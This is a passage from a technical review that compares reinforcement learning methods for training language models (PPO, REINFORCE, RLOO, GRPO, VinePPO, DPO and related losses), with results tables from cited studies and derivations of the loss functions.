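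This result may mean that the variance was already so low that reducing it didn't help, as Ahmadian and colleagues conclude, or that the critic was so inaccurate that relying on it did harm. Lowering λ changes variance and bias together, so the test cannot separate the two explanations. Some of their other results suggest that variance still mattered. RLOO, which reduces variance without adding bias, beat REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline in every setting they tried, although it also used more samples.

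Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and turning it off did no harm. Removing the probability ratio as well improved results slightly, if anything. But these runs took only two gradient steps on each batch. Clipping cannot act on the first step, and a learning rate of 10^−6 keeps the policy at the second step close to the policy at the first. The low figure therefore reflects both the strong starting policy and how little the training reused its data.

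With λ = 1 and no clipping or probability ratio, PPO becomes what Ahmadian and colleagues call vanilla policy gradient. This method still trains a critic and gives each token its own advantage, so comparing it with REINFORCE tests whether modelling partial responses helps.

### The win rates

For the main comparison, the team trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on HH, Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Within each of these three settings, all the online methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to test prompts against the dataset's reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

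| Method | Responses per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | none | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

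REINFORCE did at least as well as vanilla policy gradient in all three settings, so treating the whole response as one action did not hurt performance, and it saved the memory a critic would need. RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but it also had more responses to learn from. Comparing REINFORCE with PPO is fairer because each used one response per prompt, and REINFORCE led by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. DPO beat both of them on HH.

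RLOO also made better use of its samples than RAFT. With two responses per prompt, RLOO beat RAFT with four in both Pythia settings and came within about a point of it on Llama. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5, RAFT's reward dropped much further than RLOO's at the two higher levels. This matters for RLHF because a learned reward is always noisy. RAFT's whole update depends on which response ranks first, and noise can change that. A strong KL penalty can change the ranking too, and at β = 0.25 and above RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference policy.

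### Was PPO a fair opponent?

PPO's result on HH with Llama looks suspicious. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, and an answer of about a dozen words will usually lose that comparison. Vanilla policy gradient, which is closely related to PPO and uses the same kind of critic, averaged 39.1 tokens and had a win rate 20 points higher than PPO's.

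A gap this large between such similar methods suggests that PPO was poorly tuned. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and they list sensitivity to tuning among PPO's drawbacks. Later in 2024, Xu and colleagues found that careful tuning can greatly improve PPO's results. The 3-point gap on TL;DR probably reflects PPO's disadvantage against REINFORCE better than the 23-point gap on HH does. Even so, a method that needs little tuning has a practical advantage.

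Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments also did not study over-optimisation. They took each win rate from the checkpoint with the highest test reward, which is a proxy reward. If the policy had already begun to exploit the reward model, an earlier checkpoint might have won more comparisons. The GPT-4 win rates give some independent evidence of quality, but the team did not check them against human judgements or track them through training. The results therefore show which method reached good answers under one training recipe, but give little evidence about which would keep its quality under longer optimisation.

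### Simpler losses and the need for a baseline

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar ablation on GRPO with verifiable rewards. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, they removed the ratio and clipping but kept the standardised group advantages. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school mathematics problems. The simplified method beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons across nine benchmarks, mostly by small margins. For the largest model, it averaged 38.3% on English mathematics, against 37.3% for GRPO. These results are stronger evidence that clipping was unnecessary than that removing it improves performance.

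Even with a strong starting policy, training needs some way to identify below-average responses. When the baseline was removed as well, REINFORCE on raw rewards became unstable, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.9% on the same English benchmarks after training, down from 32.8% before. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format 0.1, so no response had a negative multiplier, and even a wrong answer in the right format became slightly more likely. Training only on responses with positive advantages also failed, and the smallest model collapsed within 20 steps.

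The choice of baseline can matter more on tasks with many steps. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with REINFORCE++ on agents that play text games, move through a simulated world and search for information. Neither method has a critic, so the comparison does not test PPO. The methods differ mainly in the baseline, because GRPO normalises rewards within a group and REINFORCE++ normalises them across the whole batch.

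| Task (verifiable reward) | Model | Before training | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft (text game) | 3B | 14.0 | 28.0 | 75.0 |
| TextCraft (text game) | 7B | 42.0 | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| BabyAI (simulated world) | 3B | 52.2 | 70.0 | 93.3 |
| BabyAI (simulated world) | 7B | 66.7 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Search | 3B | 13.5 | 13.3 | 25.8 |
| Search | 7B | 18.8 | 24.0 | 34.0 |

Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's "learned baseline", although GRPO computes its baseline directly from the sampled rewards. On all three tasks, the gap is wider for the 3-billion-parameter model, which began with lower scores. This fits the claim that a strong starting policy makes noise reduction less important, though a comparison of only two model sizes is weak evidence.

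### Why critics fail on long responses

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) examined whether PPO's critic predicts rewards well enough to be useful. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a verifiable reward for the right final answer. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy complete it 256 times and counted the successes. The critic's predictions started out poor, and even late in training only about 65% of them fell within 0.05 of the true value. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of training.

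Explained variance, the usual diagnostic, did not reveal this. It measures the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score well by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Its predictions then work reasonably well as a baseline but poorly for assigning credit to individual steps.

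VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh samples. At each step of a solution, the policy generates nine continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value of that point. The advantage of a step is the change in value from its start to its end. PPO with λ = 0 uses the same formula, but VinePPO's value estimates are unbiased, unlike a critic's. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both mathematics datasets. Each update took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller.

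This supports the second explanation of the λ test, that relying on the critic hurt because the critic was inaccurate. It also leads Kazemnejad and colleagues to treat a capable starting model as a reason to use more computation on each update, since a valuable model is worth updating carefully. Ahmadian and colleagues instead see a capable starting model as a reason to simplify. Both groups reject biased advantages, but they disagree about whether it is worth finding out which part of a response earned the reward. The answer depends on whether the response has distinct steps that can succeed or fail, which are common in solutions to competition problems but rare in two-sentence summaries.

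Length makes the critic's errors worse in another way. Under GAE, the reward at the end of a response of T tokens enters the first token's advantage with a direct weight of λ^(T−1), and the critic's predictions supply the rest. At λ = 0.95, this weight is about 5% for a 60-token answer and less than 10^−22 for a 1,000-token one. The early tokens of a long solution then learn almost entirely from the critic. *SPO++* (2026) lists two repairs: its survey of related methods describes VC-PPO, which pretrains the critic and lets it use different GAE targets from the policy's, and VAPO, which also adapts λ to the length of the response. VAPO sets

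λ = 1 − 1/(αT)

where α is a constant. With α = 1.5, the final reward keeps a weight of about 51% at the first token of any long response.

Another approach is to build a better critic. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tests generative critics, which are language models that generate text to reach an estimate, and finds that they outperform ordinary critics in the long run. It also reports that methods with a critic learn more from each sample than methods without one.

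### When reducing noise is worth some bias

Whether a biased but less noisy gradient is better depends on how many samples each update averages, because averaging removes noise and leaves bias untouched. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe each method with two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, and equals 1 if the average points in exactly the right direction. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single-sample estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

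c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose a critic lowers the noise scale from 1,000 to 100, but its errors reduce the alignment from 1 to 0.8.

| Batch size | With critic (c = 0.8, ν = 100) | Without critic (c = 1, ν = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Methods with a critic do better than those without one when batches are small, but worse when batches are large. Wei and colleagues found much the same pattern in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models and verifiable rewards. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by about 2 to 3 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and above. On command-line agent tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

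When the critic's computation is counted, GRPO is more efficient than PPO only at large batch sizes. For the command-line agents, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using about a quarter of the computation, an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18 to 29% less computation. These results probably overstate the critic's benefit, because Wei and colleagues pretrained it and let it see reference answers or the tests used for grading. The command-line experiments also used only one training run per setting.

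Response length helps explain why the crossover point moves. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues prove that the variance of the basic policy-gradient estimate is at most C × H, where H is the number of actions and C bounds the average squared length of one action's gradient. We can use this bound for a rough check of the strong-start argument by taking the gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The average squared length for one token is then 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. This is almost 1 for a policy that gives 32,000 tokens equal probability, and between 0.48 and 0.64 for one that gives its top token 60%. By this measure, concentration cuts the bound roughly in half, while lengthening the response from 60 tokens to 6,000 multiplies it by 100.

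A critic helps least when answers are short and batches are large, and Ahmadian and colleagues worked in that setting. They generated 512 responses per batch for Pythia and 2,048 for Llama, and on HH most methods' answers were only a few dozen tokens long. If the same relation holds for learned rewards, their result depends on short answers and large batches as well as on the starting policy.

### Stale samples

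Clipping rarely took effect in those experiments because the samples came from a recent version of the policy. In agent training, samples are often older. One attempt at a coding task may take minutes and another hours, and a system that waits for the slowest leaves most of its processors idle. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by using each response as soon as it is finished, but by then the policy has changed since the response began. GRPO adds a further delay because it cannot compute an advantage until every response in the group is complete.

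In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hou, Li and colleagues return to a critic for this reason. Their method, SAO, samples one response per prompt and uses the critic as the baseline. It also ignores any token whose probability ratio is outside a fixed range, including tokens that PPO would still push back towards that range. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool and a verifiable reward. Standard GRPO reached 84.2% on the 2025 AIME competition but collapsed after about 160 steps. With SAO's token rule added, GRPO trained stably and reached 93.5%, and the full method reached 97.3%. Most of the improvement came from ignoring out-of-range tokens, and the rest came from the critic and the single-response design.

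The critic needed careful training. Hou and colleagues pretrained it on a large dataset, updated it twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers. An unmodified VAPO, which also has a critic, collapsed. Replacing SAO's critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt gave decent results, but they were well below SAO's. According to *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up that aims to avoid the pretraining, errors from an uncalibrated critic become the main problem without it. SAO has nevertheless been used successfully in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

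Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, also use one response per prompt and verifiable rewards, but handle stale data without a critic. Their method uses the batch's average reward as the baseline and has no clipping. It measures how far each token's probability has moved since the policy generated the response, and discards the whole response if the average movement exceeds a threshold. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates on responses about four updates old, and its average score on two years of AIME problems rose from 21.7% to 33.7%.

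Without the threshold, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. When Hu and colleagues masked individual tokens instead of whole responses, training collapsed near update 1,200. SAO relies on masking tokens, and Hou and colleagues report runs of about 1,000 steps, too short to reveal a collapse that late. The models and settings differ, so SAO may not share the problem, but these short runs are weak evidence that it is stable.

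In a controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues' batch-average baseline came within 0.5 points of a group baseline, but only when every response had equal weight in the loss. When every token had equal weight, long failed responses dominated the update, and the policy's answers grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit. In AgentGym-RL, REINFORCE++ may therefore have lost to GRPO because of how its loss and baseline interacted, rather than because a batch average is always too crude.

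### Sparse rewards and learned scores

Verifiable rewards are often all or nothing, and most attempts at a hard task receive no reward. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no success, and GRPO and RLOO get no signal from those groups. A critic cannot add information that the rewards lack, but it can help the policy learn more from a rare success by identifying the steps that made it more likely, provided that its predictions are better than those Kazemnejad and colleagues measured.

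A reward model gives every response a graded score, so ties are rare and almost every group contains a usable comparison. This weakens the case for a critic in ordinary RLHF, as do the fairly short answers and developers' ability to keep the samples fresh. However, a critic copied from the reward model starts with some information about what earns a high score, though that information comes from complete answers and may be misleading for unfinished ones.

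It is less clear whether developers can drop the critic when they use a reward model to train agents or score very long answers. Long responses and stale samples would cause the same difficulties as they do with verifiable rewards, and the reward itself would be less reliable. No study cited here has yet tested this combination, since Ahmadian and colleagues tested learned rewards only on short answers and the later studies tested long tasks only with verifiable rewards.

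## What happens when the starting policy is weak?

Ahmadian and colleagues argue for simple optimisers on the assumption that the starting policy already gives mostly sensible answers. When the starting policy is weak, changing the optimiser seldom helps, because PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO all update the policy using differences in reward among its own responses. If the policy never writes a good answer to a prompt, it can improve on that prompt only through what it learns from other prompts.

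### Groups with nothing to compare

If four responses to a prompt all fail a test and get a reward of 0, RLOO and GRPO give each an advantage of 0, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt, ignoring any KL penalty. If every reward in training is 0, PPO's critic and REINFORCE's running average don't help, because both soon predict 0 too.

When each response succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^8. This is 94% at p = 0.3 but only 8% at p = 0.01. Reaching 94% at p = 0.01 would take 284 responses to the prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because every response in every group failed the check.

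When a weak policy produces only bad answers, a learned reward model rarely gives them exactly the same score, so the lack of a useful training signal is harder to see. Four equally bad answers might score 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99 because of small errors in the reward model. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so the policy would train on this noise as strongly as on real differences in quality. RLOO's small advantages would limit the damage, but the policy would still learn nothing useful.

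### Reward variance and the size of the gradient

Too few samples are only part of the problem. Even the exact gradient, averaged over every possible response, is close to zero when the policy's likely responses earn similar rewards. A simplified policy in which each response has its own logit shows why. The derivative of the expected reward V with respect to the logit of response y is

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

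If one response has probability p and reward 1, and all others have reward 0, then the expected reward V is p, and its derivative with respect to the successful response's logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.21 at p = 0.3 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning on the same response maximises log π(y), whose derivative with respect to that logit is 1 − p, or 0.999 at p = 0.001. A demonstration therefore has the most effect when the policy rarely produces the successful response, while reinforcement learning has almost no effect in that case.

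In this example, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general bound for language models. For any prompt,

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses, L is the length of a response, and γ measures how strongly the logits react to changes in the weights. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each batch. Adam doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with little reward variance still make up a negligible part of it.

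Reward variance differs from the variance of the gradient estimates, which baselines are meant to reduce. Training goes best when rewards differ a lot between responses but gradient estimates differ little between batches.

The 2023 experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small and now very old, with task metrics or learned classifiers as rewards and no human feedback. In three of the seven datasets, including NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, the outputs for many prompts received low rewards that barely varied. The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so their likely outputs were all about equally bad. On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a training reward of 0.101, while supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO reached 0.537. Raising the learning rate, sampling at a higher temperature and adding a bonus for varied output all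 failed to improve on PPO's default settings.

Razin and colleagues also trained small classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on inputs with low reward variance, whereas supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least in proportion to 1/s² with reinforcement learning, and at most in proportion to log(1/s) with supervised training. At s = 0.03, these expressions are about 1,100 and 3.5.

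### Why a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly

Reward variance depends on the reward model as well as the policy. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, but accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and their gold rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores the answers 0, 0.01 and 1. It ranks every pair correctly but barely separates A and B, which the policy writes almost all the time. A second model scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, which puts B and C in the wrong order. By the formula above, B's logit initially rises about 120 times as fast under the second model, so the gold reward improves much sooner. With enough training, though, the policy would settle on B under the second model and on C under the first.

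Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this can happen at almost any level of accuracy. They then tested it by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on learned rewards. The gold reward came from ArmoRM, a public reward model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of response pairs from the starting policy and an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, which kept its accuracy perfect but lowered its variance. All the models' scores were on a common scale, so their variances are comparable.

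| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could then fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

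After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of the two measures predicted improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial compressed model, and the comparison covers only a handful of reward models. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) cites this work as establishing that variance matters more than accuracy, which is too strong. In a separate experiment with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise to match.

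The best reward model also varied with the starting policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models and found the same difficulty on a larger scale. Even accuracy measures adjusted for the starting policy had correlations below 0.4 with the improvement in gold reward, and some were negative. A high score on a public leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will suit a particular policy, especially a weak policy whose answers are very different from the leaderboard's. Training the reward model on comparisons of the policy's own answers helps. In the table, the proxy trained this way had twice the reward variance of the one trained on the dataset and ranked the policy's answers more accurately.

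### Getting stuck on mediocre answers

Training can also stall when the policy's responses do differ in quality. For example, a policy might give an excellent answer with probability 0.001, a mediocre one with probability 0.2, and one of many bad answers otherwise. If the rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the excellent answer has the larger advantage, but the policy produces the mediocre one 200 times as often. The mediocre answer's logit therefore rises about 176 times as fast. As the mediocre answer becomes more likely, the excellent one becomes even rarer. Eventually almost every sample scores 0.8, so the reward variance approaches zero, and the gradient shrinks with it.

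Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified policy trained without a KL penalty, that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would then speed up learning. Since their proof uses exact gradients, larger groups would not remove the delay.

They found a similar effect with verifiable rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two writing constraints at once. In some cases, the policy learned only the easier constraint when it got half marks for meeting one, but learned both when it was rewarded only for complete success. Without half marks, though, a weak policy may never earn any reward, and for some pairs of constraints training worked only with them.

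Getting stuck on mediocre answers may also explain a puzzling result from Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, using GSPO with four responses per prompt. The rule-based reward averaged scores for syntactic quality (following the notation's rules), pragmatic quality (being simple enough to understand) and semantic quality (matching a reference diagram). Both models had general instruction training, but only some runs began with supervised fine-tuning on diagrams.

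| Model | Fine-tuned on diagrams first? | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid outputs (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | yes | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama 8B | no | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 |
| Qwen 14B | yes | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 14B | no | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 | 94 |

Without fine-tuning on diagrams, Llama converged on diagrams that were fairly simple but broke many of the rules. Rombach and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every candidate was so poor that ranking them gave only noise. But the pragmatic score was high, which suggests that the policy instead found an easy source of reward and stopped exploring.

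Their other runs also cast doubt on the claim that Llama needed the fine-tuning. Without it, Llama reached a syntactic score of 0.867 and produced 93 valid outputs under a reward that gave extra weight to semantic quality. Two separately coded versions of the equal-weight reward, which should have behaved identically, gave syntactic scores of 0.664 and 0.839 without fine-tuning, so chance may account for much of the gap. A fine-tuned Llama also fell to 0.662 under a reward that emphasised syntax. Fine-tuning made good results more likely but did not guarantee them, and it slightly lowered semantic quality for Qwen.

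### How early can reinforcement learning begin?

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) measured how capable a model must be before reinforcement learning works. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, then trained each intermediate checkpoint further in several ways. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with 32 responses per prompt, a verifiable reward for the correct final answer and a small reward for formatting.

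The measure of success here is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct. For a checkpoint pre-trained on only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, applying GRPO directly to the checkpoint matched supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, so the measure can be used to predict, with little compute, whether training will help. This works because pass@k estimates how often a group of responses will contain one worth reinforcing.

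The 18% comes from a successful run, but some runs from checkpoints pre-trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens failed. In a failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but the reward on held-out problems reached only 0.1, which the policy could earn from formatting alone. On the harder MATH problems, direct GRPO lagged behind the two-stage method throughout. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training narrowed the gap, but using a 4-billion-parameter model did not. The original pre-training data were already about 20% mathematics, so a model trained on ordinary web text would probably need more than 4 billion tokens.

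The two approaches affected the range of answers differently. GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly, but after supervised fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. A toy case shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@32 falls. If a policy solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, its average pass@1 is 27.5% and its average pass@32 is about 90%. If training makes it always solve the first and never the second, both averages become 50%.

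Bansal and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, restricts exploration, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. In the two-stage runs, supervised fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 considerably, so GRPO had less room to improve it than in the direct runs. After 10 billion tokens, both approaches ended with similar pass@32 on GSM8K.

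### What to do before reinforcement learning

The first step is to sample several responses to each training prompt and check how often their rewards differ. *What Broke & Why* recommends such a check before any run. If the reward is learned, someone also needs to confirm that the higher-scoring answers really are better.

If the groups contain little to learn from, supervised fine-tuning is the most direct remedy, and a small amount can be enough. In Razin and colleagues' 2023 experiments, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full fine-tuning when the policy was first fine-tuned on only 1% of the NarrativeQA inputs, for 40% of the usual number of steps. A few demonstrations can be enough to get the policy to attempt the right task, and its responses then begin to differ in quality.

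Easier prompts can help a weak policy learn without demonstrations. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a verifiable reward to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded at first, and Dr. GRPO made no progress. VinePPO failed too, because its extra continuations all failed, so every step had the same estimated value of zero. Using a stronger model to judge individual steps produced differences in reward, but the policy learned to repeat characters instead of solving the task.

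Easier prompts can help a weak policy learn hard ones, but they need to exercise the same skill. When Prakash and Buvanesh replaced half the training problems with graphs of five branches of five nodes, ordinary Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard ones. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to check only two branches. Graphs with five branches of two nodes did not help either, because the model could solve them by simple lookup.

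Generating more responses per prompt is a less promising remedy. Bansal and colleagues trained on problems that their model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts, and found that 5 responses per prompt led to similar final accuracy as 64 but used far less computation. Training on very hard prompts can even make a model worse. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem with a verifiable reward. The problem's difficulty made little difference unless the model solved it less than 5% of the time, when accuracy on other problems dropped sharply. GRPO's group advantages reduced this risk.

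Too much supervised fine-tuning creates the opposite problem, a policy that rarely varies its answers. If a policy gives the same answer 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight samples contain an alternative, however good the alternative is. Training on varied demonstrations can prevent this. When trained on about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, Bansal and colleagues' supervised models had higher pass@8 and pass@32 than models trained directly with GRPO. Few developers can afford that many good solutions to every problem.

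Another option is to keep using demonstrations during reinforcement learning. At each step, Bansal and colleagues computed separate supervised and GRPO updates and applied their average. This gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, and it avoided the loss of 5 to 8 percentage points on general benchmarks that followed supervised fine-tuning. However, pass@1 was lower than with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO alone, so the method is better suited to a policy that will be trained further than to one that is ready for release.

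## Can direct preference methods such as DPO replace reinforcement learning?

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs, much like a classifier. It needs no separate reward model or critic, and it generates no text during training. In comparisons from 2024, well-tuned PPO usually did somewhat better, most clearly on code. A 2025 study traced most of DPO's disadvantage to its fixed data, because DPO matched GRPO once the pairs came from the current policy. But the new pairs have to be labelled, so this version of DPO needs the text generation and scoring that the original avoided.

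### Deriving the DPO loss

The exact solution gives the optimal policy for a known reward:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Rafailov and colleagues used this formula in reverse, to find the reward for which a given policy is optimal. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

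r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β log[π_opt(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π_opt(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

Now replace π_opt with the policy in training, π, and write

ρ = log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

The loss for training a reward model, −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), then becomes the DPO loss:

−log σ(βρ)

The policy's implicit reward for a response y is β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]. In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, the reference probabilities were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the optimal probabilities were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The implicit rewards are therefore −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z = 0.77.

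Each training step moves the weights in the direction

β · σ(−βρ) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)]

DPO's update adds the gradient of the winner's log-probability and subtracts the loser's, both scaled by the same positive multiplier. This multiplier includes the factor σ(−βρ), which is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference policy. The factor rises to 0.88 if the implicit reward favours the loser by two points, and falls to 0.12 if it favours the winner by two points. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

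Because the data are fixed, developers can compute the reference probabilities once and then train with only the policy in memory. The responses should ideally come from the reference policy. When they come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the winning responses and use it as the reference policy, to reduce the mismatch with the data.

### IPO, SLiC and the shape of the loss

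*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same substitution works for other ways of fitting a reward model. Any suitable function f that decreases at zero gives a loss f(βρ). DPO uses the logistic loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO) the squared loss, and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) the hinge loss. The original SLiC also includes a supervised term, which this formula omits. The table gives each loss at four values of m = βρ.

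| Method | f(m) | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three losses fall as m rises from zero to 1. Beyond 1, DPO's logistic loss keeps falling, SLiC's stays flat, and IPO's rises. The difference matters because most datasets contain each pair only once, with a single winner. On such a pair, DPO's loss keeps falling however large m gets, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that DPO may therefore end up with a policy that always gives the same answer.

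IPO avoids this by starting from a different objective, the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus τ times the KL divergence. The optimal policy has the same form as before, with this win probability in place of the reward and τ in place of β. Suppose one response always beats another, and the comparison policy writes each of them half the time. If a response counts as winning half its comparisons with itself, the two win probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. They differ by 0.5, so the optimal ρ is 0.5/τ, and the IPO loss is

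(ρ − 1/(2τ))²

This equals the squared loss in the table with β = 2τ, up to a constant factor. At τ = 0.1 the target is ρ = 5, so training should raise the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to e⁵ ≈ 148 times its value under the reference policy, and no higher.

None of these losses contains a KL penalty as such. Near ρ = 0, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − βρ/2 + (βρ)²/8

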